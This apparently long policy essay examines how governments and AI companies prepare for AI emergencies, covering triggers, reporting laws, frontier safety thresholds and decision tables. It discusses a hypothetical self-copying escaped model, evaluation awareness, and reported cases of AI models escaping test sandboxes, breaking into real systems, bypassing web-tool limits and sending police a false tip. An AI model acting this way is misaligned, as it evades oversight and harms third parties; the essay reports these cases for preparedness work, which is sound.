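Legal force best explains whether officials act on a trigger. The bank triggers are the only ones in the table that reliably led to action, while officials set aside Britain's non-binding Covid alert levels the first time they were inconvenient. But a binding rule works only as well as the measure that triggers it. Congress chose capital partly because it is hard to dispute, and measures that are hard to dispute tend to show trouble late. Early signals are noisier, so officials are reluctant to be bound by them and more likely to explain them away, as Lee County did. GAO has asked for earlier triggers backed by "early and forceful" action, which would legally require officials to act on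 some false alarms.

Ownership matters because it makes someone responsible for bringing out the plan when it is needed. Paulson had asked for the memo, and Kashkari had helped to write it and went on to run the office that spent the money, so nobody had to search for the plan in September. Three Japanese bodies had SPEEDI's maps, and each could assume that telling the prime minister was somebody else's job. Practice can't make up for unclear ownership. Japanese officials had used SPEEDI in drills, but the plant's data always arrived in those drills, so they didn't learn what to do without it.

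Freedom to depart from a plan helped the Treasury, which had committed itself to acting and then needed to change its method because the first option in its plan was too slow. It did harm when bank supervisors and Lee County used it to put off acting at all. A framework could let officials change the method but make it harder for them to delay, for instance by letting them override a trigger only if they sign and publish their reasons the same day. American wildfire managers already record their reasons for every large fire. Under such a rule, a supervisor who kept a bank on a watch list for 631 days would have had to justify the delay in writing repeatedly.

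## What would governments have to decide in an AI emergency, and what have they prepared?

When a bank is failing, its supervisor knows which bank it is, who has authority over it and what the law allows. In an AI emergency, officials might have to find out the equivalent facts while responding. To identify gaps in preparation, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests imagining a single case and asking who would do what if it happened today. In its example, a company's unreleased model copies itself onto computers rented over the internet from a cloud provider.

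### Six decisions about one escaped model

Officials would first have to decide whether the report was true. Suppose a cloud provider notices that a customer nobody can trace is running something that looks like the company's model. The customer may be a licensed user with poor paperwork. A thief may have stolen the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Or the model may have copied itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, among them deception, manipulation and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If the developer had already seen such signs, self-copying would be easier to believe, but officials couldn't use them to identify what was running on a particular server.

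Officials can't put off working out what caused an AI emergency, because their response depends on the cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the top committee of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. A threat that might restrain a foreign government would probably be useless against an AI system acting alone.

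Governments would next have to decide who is in charge. A cybersecurity agency, the police, an AI safety institute and the intelligence services could all claim the case, or each could assume that another was handling it, as happened with Japan's radiation maps in 2011. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) discusses WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some English hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web address.

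Then officials must choose whom to tell. The developer and the cloud provider need to know at once. Other providers could look for more copies of the model, and foreign governments could search servers that the first government can't reach. But each extra person told makes a leak more likely, and a leak would warn a thief, or the model itself if it can read the news.

Deciding what to shut off is probably the hardest choice. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists steps for the first 48 hours of a related emergency, in which a company is losing control of a model that speeds up its own research. The government would halt the model's development, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. For stolen weights, the paper focuses mostly on prevention, because a government has few options once the weights have spread. *AI Loss of Control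 Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, where only defences that society built beforehand would help.

Even when control can be recovered, the government has to decide how much to switch off. Suspending one account costs almost nothing. Suppose suspending all the provider's customers costs $200 million a day, and a second copy hidden among them would do $1 billion of damage in that day. Suspending everyone is then worthwhile only if the chance of a second copy is above 20%.

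Officials also need the legal power to act, because they may have to make a provider open its records or cut off a paying customer. A provider might well cooperate without an order, but a government without that power cannot compel one that refuses. Powers that lawmakers grant in advance can matter a great deal. In September 2008, American regulators used a law only weeks old to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

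Finally, officials have to decide when to lift the restrictions. If they find no more copies of the AI system, they still can't be sure that there are none. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that a second copy exists, and search providers that own 80% of the computers able to run it. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. Searching 95% would bring it down to about 5%. Both figures assume that the search never overlooks a copy on the computers it covers, so the real chances would probably be higher. Whether 17% is low enough depends on how much harm the restrictions do, and officials would do better to choose an acceptable level before the search.

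### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In the PHP case, people had to make several of these choices within hours, although no model had escaped. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers using AI models found two flaws in it that together let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called them among the most impactful security issues in recent memory and said AI had found them before attackers did. Researchers at the security firm Wiz said the models had also made it much easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working attack, according to *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026).

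The plan was to publish the flaws and the fixes together, but the flaws leaked a day early, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes, and Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the release. So the people managing the disclosure had less control over its timing than they thought.

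Website owners had to choose between staying online and shutting down until they had installed the fix. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre took its own site offline as a precaution. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Operators spent much of the day on more basic questions. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them trying to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had installed. Updating WordPress, the website software, did not fix the PHP it runs on.

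Governments mostly gave advice. They urged immediate patching while companies such as Cisco checked their own products (Kovacs, 2026, *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). On 26 October, after the first fixes, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further serious flaw that was not getting an emergency patch. SC Media UK wrote around the same time that nobody had reported mass exploitation. That doesn't show whether the sites that closed were right to, because their owners could only judge the risk as it looked when they decided.

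Preparation can most easily save the hours that operators spent finding out what they were running. For an escaped AI model, the equivalent preparation would be a list of the providers with enough suitable chips to run it, with a contact at each.

### Playbooks

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the threats to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese law divides every emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025 the national standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend measures for each phase.

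China uses the same emergency system for AI as for floods and epidemics, so its officials should have less trouble than most deciding who is in charge. But the guidelines mainly address the companies that provide AI services, and Zhang's team thinks China's preparations are still underdeveloped. Most Chinese AI rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security breaches. The team wants regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures.

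US planning for AI emergencies is recent. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI. They also imagined worried employees at an AI company who would not know whom in government to call. They recommended a hotline with trained staff, regular interviews with employees, inspectors inside the companies, an AI emergency unit and drills. One of the few sources of information they identified was a 2023 executive order that required developers to share safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 then called for updates to federal incident-response plans.

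Most of the detailed planning for an escaped model comes from outside government. In October 2025 RAND published *The case for AI loss of control response planning*, which includes an outline for such a plan. A month earlier the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents*. Mengesha and colleagues think both cover one class of threat thoroughly but leave out the others, and they place Wasil's work in the same group. An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments had no common way to analyse such incidents and no clear thresholds for when one should trigger an emergency response. A minister could use much of this work, but none of it gives an official any duty or authority to act.

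### Reporting duties

Lawmakers have done the most work on whom to notify. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. The deadline is normally 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but Zhang's team notes that it is 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

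One of the EU's two sets of rules, Article 73 of its AI Act, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents. Mengesha's team writes that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for some systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even if Article 73 formally kept its start date, it will probably have little effect until the other duties begin, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems.

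An escaped frontier model would more likely fall under the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models. The voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, calls for a report within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Wasil's team wanted the government to act within 48 hours in such an emergency, so a report could meet the five-day deadline and still arrive too late.

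Some of these laws might not require a report at all. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that under SB 53 stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. All four kinds of serious incident in the EU's Act also require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. If the model on the rented servers has not yet caused harm, its developer may have no duty to report it. The one SB 53 provision that would help covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but the developer would have to know about the deception.

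Gomez's team also notes that developers see most of the early warnings and have the least incentive to pass them on. A legal duty to report is the obvious remedy, and the deadlines above are a real improvement on 2024. But the government still has to respond to a report, and Mengesha's team says the laws assume that whoever receives it can trace the cause and contain the damage.

### Triggers

Governments have few official triggers for acting in an AI emergency. AI companies set thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, but these commit only the companies to act. Gomez and colleagues have proposed a set of triggers for deciding when an incident needs an international response.

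Officials would work through eight criteria in order. They would first ask whether AI was a cause and whether an exclusion, such as military use, applies. Then they would check for events they always escalate: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. For any other incident, they would ask whether it shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it is crossing borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether it was a near miss. The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

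The escaped model would trigger escalation under the third criterion before it had harmed anyone, so that criterion fits the scenario much better than the harm-based laws do. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose rules require a country to report a single case of smallpox.

The team tried the framework on ten incidents and got five escalations, two alerts and three discards. The escalations included a spying campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. An escaped model could present the same problem, since officials may not know for days whether a model or a thief is responsible. However, the always-escalate list covers stolen weights too.

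The test is modest, because the team assessed its own framework on incidents it had picked, and it says other assessors might judge them differently. The severity scale also gave odd results. Sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots never rose above level 3 of 5 in any single category, and escalated only when the team grouped many small harms together.

### Agreements and powers drafted in advance

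Chatham House recommends preparing the diplomacy and the law before a crisis. Its researchers argue that progress on binding international AI rules has stalled and may become possible only after a major shock, when there will be no time to negotiate from scratch. They want "off-the-shelf" agreements, with the main obligations and wording settled and the rest in modules that governments can match to the crisis. Their model is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A US-led draft to phase down certain refrigerant gases was ready years before countries agreed to it in 2016.

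At home, governments would prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict AI systems and open international channels, all under court supervision. This would settle whether officials have the legal power to act, but it depends on choosing the right conditions, which Chatham House leaves to each government.

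The 2008 Treasury memo suggests that preparing options in advance is useful and that the modular design is sensible, because the Treasury ended up using an option it had not favoured. The refrigerant example is weaker support because negotiators had years to finish that agreement, but might have only days if a model escaped. Chatham House concedes that whether anyone uses a draft will depend on political will at the time.

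### Capability-based planning

All of these preparations assume a particular kind of emergency, and Britain's influenza plan showed how that can go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues instead start with the capabilities a government needs in many different emergencies.

They first build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether few or many people have access to the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. This method is meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most. When the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 of them were about terrorism.

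Next they list government capabilities, each of which joins an action to a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". They found 65. Raters then take one capability and one scenario at a time and answer three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

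They then score effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3. A side-effect score of 1 means the only downside of using the capability is the money and effort it takes. A 3 means the harm lasts for years or falls on people who were at little risk from the original threat.

Suppose, as an invented example, that raters consider the ability to cut off a deployed system applicable and necessary in the escaped-model scenario, and think no government could improvise it. They score it 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects. The ability passes a "no-regret" rule, which requires at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects, but fails a "do no harm" rule, which allows at most 1 for side effects. Raters repeat this for every capability and scenario, then rank the capabilities under each rule by the share of scenarios in which they pass. Nobody has to estimate how likely each scenario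 is.

The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the team itself rated each one at most twice. Under most rules, the same two ranked highest: mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If that result holds up, a government could start on them without first agreeing how cautious to be. But under the rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed systems passed in 32%. Coordination takes few resources and helps a little almost everywhere, so it will do well under any rule that rewards breadth. A government that followed most of the rules might therefore coordinate very well but be unable to cut off deployed systems.

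The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so on those ratings a government with 11 of them might fail almost as badly as one with none.

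The team says its results are tentative, with good reason. A full table would pair 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, giving 1,820 ratings, and the pilot covered at most a fifth of them. Many ratings are guesses about things no government has tried. Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove the weighting problem, because capabilities for responding to cyberattacks will score higher if the library includes more cyberattack scenarios. The method also doesn't help governments decide when to act. For now, it is useful as a way of asking what capabilities they would need, and Britain could use it in the yearly assessment it already runs of its 23 general response capabilities. Britain's risk register treats AI as a slow, chronic risk, and according to Mengesha's team, no organisation is responsible for working out what each department would have to do in an AI crisis.

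### Does any government have a decision model?

No government seems to have published a decision model that ranks its options in an AI emergency, though one could exist in secret, since security agencies do much of this work. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) offers policymakers a structured approach to decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks and urges them to establish a framework for such decisions, which suggests that the RAND researchers did not think governments had one.

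| Preparation | Kind | Status | Decision it helps with most | Ranks options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI incident guidelines | Playbook | Official guidance | Who is in charge | No |
| Wasil's 48-hour steps | Playbook | Proposal | What to shut off | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Reporting duty | Law; New York's from 2027 | Whom to tell | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Reporting duty | Voluntary route to meeting the law | Whom to tell | No |
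| Gomez's eight criteria | Trigger | Proposal | Whom to tell abroad | No |
| Chatham House's drafts and powers | Agreements and powers | Proposal | Under what legal power | No |
| Capability-based planning | Planning method | Pilot | What to build beforehand | Ranks capabilities, not actions |

A minister could not use the table to decide whether to suspend one account or a whole cloud provider, or how long to keep searching for copies. The calculation for the cloud provider needed three figures: the cost of a day's suspension, the damage a second copy could do in that day, and the chance that one exists. Nobody can estimate the chance before the event, and any estimate of the damage would be little better than a guess. But a government could ask the large providers now what a day's suspension would cost their customers, much as it could have found out years before a foot-and-mouth outbreak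 how many animals its vets could vaccinate in a day.

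## Have the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves held?

AI companies have gone further than governments in writing down in advance what would make them act. Their frontier safety frameworks are published policies that set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. These are the closest thing to a ready-made decision framework for AI that has come under real pressure, with mixed results. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tightened its safeguards because of one of these thresholds. Since then it has dropped its promise to pause and reworded a threshold that, read literally, its models already met.

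### The parts of a framework

The frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if an AI system shows a stated capability or risk. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Holden Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and that a company needn't pay for safeguards before a model requires them. Anthropic had already published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Karnofsky later joined the company.

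A framework consists of a threshold, an evaluation, a safeguard and someone who decides. A model meets Anthropic's lower biology threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. The evaluations include trials that compare how well people plan laboratory work with and without the model. The safeguards are filters that block help with weapons and better protection against theft of the model's weights. As for who decides, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first policy committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. An outside supervisor judges whether a bank has tripped a capital trigger, but an AI company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

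At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk. By November 2025, at least 12 had published or announced frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The research organisation METR compared 12 frameworks and found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

### Capability or risk

A capability threshold is a proxy for how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limiting that risk directly, as other industries do. Under American aviation rules, for instance, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. An AI company could similarly cap how much its model may add to the chance of a cyberattack of a given size. A fixed cap would make it harder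 for the company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its latest model carries.

But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a company that has to keep its estimated risk below a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds. Officials in the outbreak example did much the same when they turned a 37% chance of severe disease into a share of patients in hospital.

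Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated how much AI could add to the damage from cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then compared the totals with and without AI. Starting from $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, they estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Keeping the increase under $1 billion, a figure taken from California law, would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

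Most of the inputs are the team's own guesses, and the calculation ignores defenders' use of AI. The $500 billion figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which by simple scaling puts the added harm between about $14 billion and $136 billion. Public access is over the limit throughout that range, so the conclusion about it is fairly robust. The conclusion about access for vetted customers depends on the guesses. The team could not produce a figure for biological weapons because there are almost no sophisticated attacks from which to estimate one.

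### When thresholds led to action

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which it called a precautionary and provisional step. The company had not established that the model crossed the lower biology threshold but could no longer rule it out. In its trials, people using the model scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that it was. Both companies put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, and the thresholds worked as their supporters had hoped.

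These were fairly easy tests, though. The required safeguards were narrow, the companies had them ready, and they could still sell the model. No company seems to have stopped a training run because a model crossed one of its thresholds. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic also made its requirement slightly easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security for model weights had to withstand. Its change log lists this as a minor revision. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study that found companies were worst at keeping their voluntary promises on the security of model weights.

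The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. In a comparison from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability, which brought in extra safeguards and an access programme for trusted users. No safeguard in Anthropic's policy applied to Mythos Preview, as Anterola and colleagues point out, because the policy had no cyber threshold.

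Anthropic held Mythos Preview back anyway. iAfrica reports that the company kept it tightly restricted because it was so good at finding security flaws. Discretion thus did at least as much as OpenAI's threshold, but outsiders could not have known in advance that Anthropic would restrict the model, or held the company to doing so. Two months later, a government order rather than a company threshold made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users.

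### Rewriting the rules

Anthropic has changed its framework repeatedly, sometimes just after it became inconvenient. The first changes were small. In 2024 the company admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's explanation, which is plausible, was that rushing makes the tests worse.

The February 2026 rewrite mattered much more. Anthropic had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible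 Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with safety goals, regular reports on risk and an appendix of commitments that make any slowdown depend on competitors' measures. Version 3.4, from July, still includes the appendix.

Anthropic argues that safety is "a collective action problem" because if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the world gets the same dangerous models from less careful developers. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's framework says that its measures will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

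Anterola and colleagues worry that this leads to a race to the bottom, because one company's weaker conditions put pressure on the others to match them. I think both arguments are right, which is a good reason for a common minimum that no single company can lower. California's law does not provide one, because it penalises developers for breaking frameworks that they write themselves.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. Within months it paused some training, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. But this freedom doesn't commit the company to pausing, and an if-then commitment is meant to settle that decision before money is at stake.

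The upper biology threshold concerns helping capable teams make novel weapons far deadlier than Covid-19. In April, Anthropic wrote that, taken at face value, the wording covered "many models already", since they gave such teams "significant help". It said this very literal reading missed the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text, which it did on 26 May. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

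A threshold that every model crosses is useless, and rigid plans did damage in the 2009 influenza pandemic, so companies need some way to correct bad wording. But Anthropic itself decided that the wording was bad, after its own models had met it. An outside body could approve such changes. Since version 3.2, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request outside review of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers, but these powers do not include a veto over the thresholds.

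Even a well-worded threshold depends on the test, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 in the biology trials, just under the 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign, and the next model did slightly worse. Anthropic published no margins of error, so these differences may be noise. Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of the behavioural test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous.

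### How far the thresholds differ

A promise that depends on rivals' safeguards requires a way to compare them. Anterola and colleagues compared the three leading companies' texts, but they used the version of Anthropic's upper biology threshold from before the May revision.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None | Two levels, based on what the model can do | One level, based on added harm |
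| Biology, lower level | Help for people with basic technical training | Help for novices with known threats | Help for actors with low to medium resources |
| Biology, upper level | Help for expert teams, with damage far beyond Covid-19 | Help for experts with a novel threat, or a model that does the work alone | None |
| Automated AI research | Twice the normal rate of progress | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress "substantially accelerating" |

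The lower biology thresholds are nearly the same, at least on paper. The widest gap is in the cyber row. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber capabilities as a serious concern but put off setting a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its reason: by the time models had such capabilities, evidence might show that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities. Version 3.0 of the policy then dropped the category, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold in April 2026, when one would have applied.

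The thresholds for AI research look very different but can be equivalent. Progress at twice the normal rate for a year gives one extra year of progress. Progress at five times the normal rate for three months gives 15 months' worth, also one extra year. Anterola's team proposes the second version as a common minimum and applies it to Mythos Preview, using a composite score from many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score rose 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview's release, or about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the normal rate of about 16 points a year, well below the proposed five times.

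However, the pace is more than the doubling that Anthropic's threshold requires. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress within one year, and the 134 days had produced only about 60% of the required extra year. At the same pace, the rest would have taken about another 12 weeks. The threshold also requires that AI's own contribution to research plausibly explain the speed-up, which a benchmark score can't show.

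### Incidents outside the thresholds

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Anthropic checked its own records only after that disclosure, according to Fortune (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that the review missed a fourth case, in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

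At a rate of three cases in 141,006, staff reading 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. Automated monitoring is the only realistic way to catch something so rare. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic has since built that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen and alerts a human.

The next disclosure involved less serious behaviour on more sensitive websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting round access restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. The company considered the real-world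 impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department it might have information about a homicide. The model sent this false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

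Capability thresholds could not have caught this, because they concern what a model is able to do, and Haiku, Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models, is the least likely to cross them. A trigger for such cases would have to be based on what models actually do, such as the number of unauthorised actions per 100,000 runs, and come with a set response for when that number gets too high. Anthropic instead chose a drastic response after the fact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The cut-off will last until Anthropic, by its own judgement, is confident that it can monitor and control its agents.

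## Would decision frameworks prepared for AI emergencies be used?

Anthropic worked out how to respond to Claude's unauthorised actions only after finding them. A government with a framework ready could respond faster, but only if officials used it. They would probably ignore a large decision model that they first saw during the emergency. They would be more likely to use a single page listing a few options and the probabilities at which to switch between them, if they had agreed on the figures in advance and knew who was supposed to apply them. The arithmetic for such a page is simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the numbers that go into it.

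### A model that may be helping attackers

Suppose police report that criminals are using a popular AI model to attack hospitals, but the evidence is thin. The government can leave the model on, make the developer restrict it to vetted customers, or make the developer withdraw it. These invented figures put every loss, from cancelled operations to lost business, on one scale:

| | Loss if the report is true | Loss if it is false | Expected loss if the chance it is true is p |
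|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it on | 200 | 0 | 200p |
| Restrict it | 70 | 10 | 10 + 60p |
| Withdraw it | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Leaving the model on and restricting it are equally good when 200p = 10 + 60p, which gives p = 10/140, or about 7%. Restricting it and withdrawing it are equally good when 10 + 60p = 30, which gives p of about 33%. The government should leave the model on below 7%, restrict it between 7% and 33%, and withdraw it above 33%. Advisers who put the chance at 10% and 30% can both support restricting it, so the minister doesn't have to decide which of them is right.

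The harm figures are more troublesome. If the attacks would do ten times as much damage, 200 becomes 2,000 and 60 becomes 600, while the cost of disrupting customers stays the same. The cut-offs fall to about 0.7% and 3%, so at a 5% chance the best choice changes from leaving the model on to withdrawing it, although nobody has learned anything new about the report. A tenfold range is realistic, since Anterola and colleagues' estimate of the extra cybercrime from public access to Claude Mythos Preview ran from about $14 billion to $136 billion.

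Restricting the model is a good choice for a government that doesn't know where in that range the truth lies. At a 5% chance, its expected loss is at most 10 higher than the best option's, compared with up to 20 for withdrawal and up to 70 for leaving the model on.

The worst-case rule and the regret rule are less useful here because they ignore probabilities. Applied to the table, both favour withdrawal however unlikely the report is to be true. A government that followed either would have to withdraw a model whenever somebody made an alarming claim about it.

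### Who would supply the inputs?

Somebody has to estimate the 5%. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a similar problem. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members after criminals had begun using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players had no trustworthy way to test the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account of the risk.

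A government that can see the developer's records can make a much better decision. Suppose officials think the report has a 5% chance of being true, and that a certain pattern in the usage logs would appear in 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones. If they find the pattern, the chance rises to 0.04/0.23, or about 17%, and they should restrict the model. If they don't find it, the chance falls to about 1% and they should leave the model on. Checking the logs reduces the expected loss from 10 to 6.7. Austin's modellers had this kind of access during Covid-19, because the city's hospitals reported admissions every day. In an AI emergency, the equivalent data would belong to a company that might lose its main product if the data looked bad.

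It is unclear who would supply the harm figure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. It is also undecided who should build the models and who should check them. An AI safety institute could at least publish a range of harm estimates for each type of attack before an emergency, so that ministers would have something to start from.

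The economic and social effects of each option should be easier to estimate, because the developer and the cloud provider know who their customers are. But governments don't seem to have asked them. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercises about rogue AI agents did not know how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, and wanted estimates. British ministers asked the Treasury for the same kind of estimates in 2020 and never got them.

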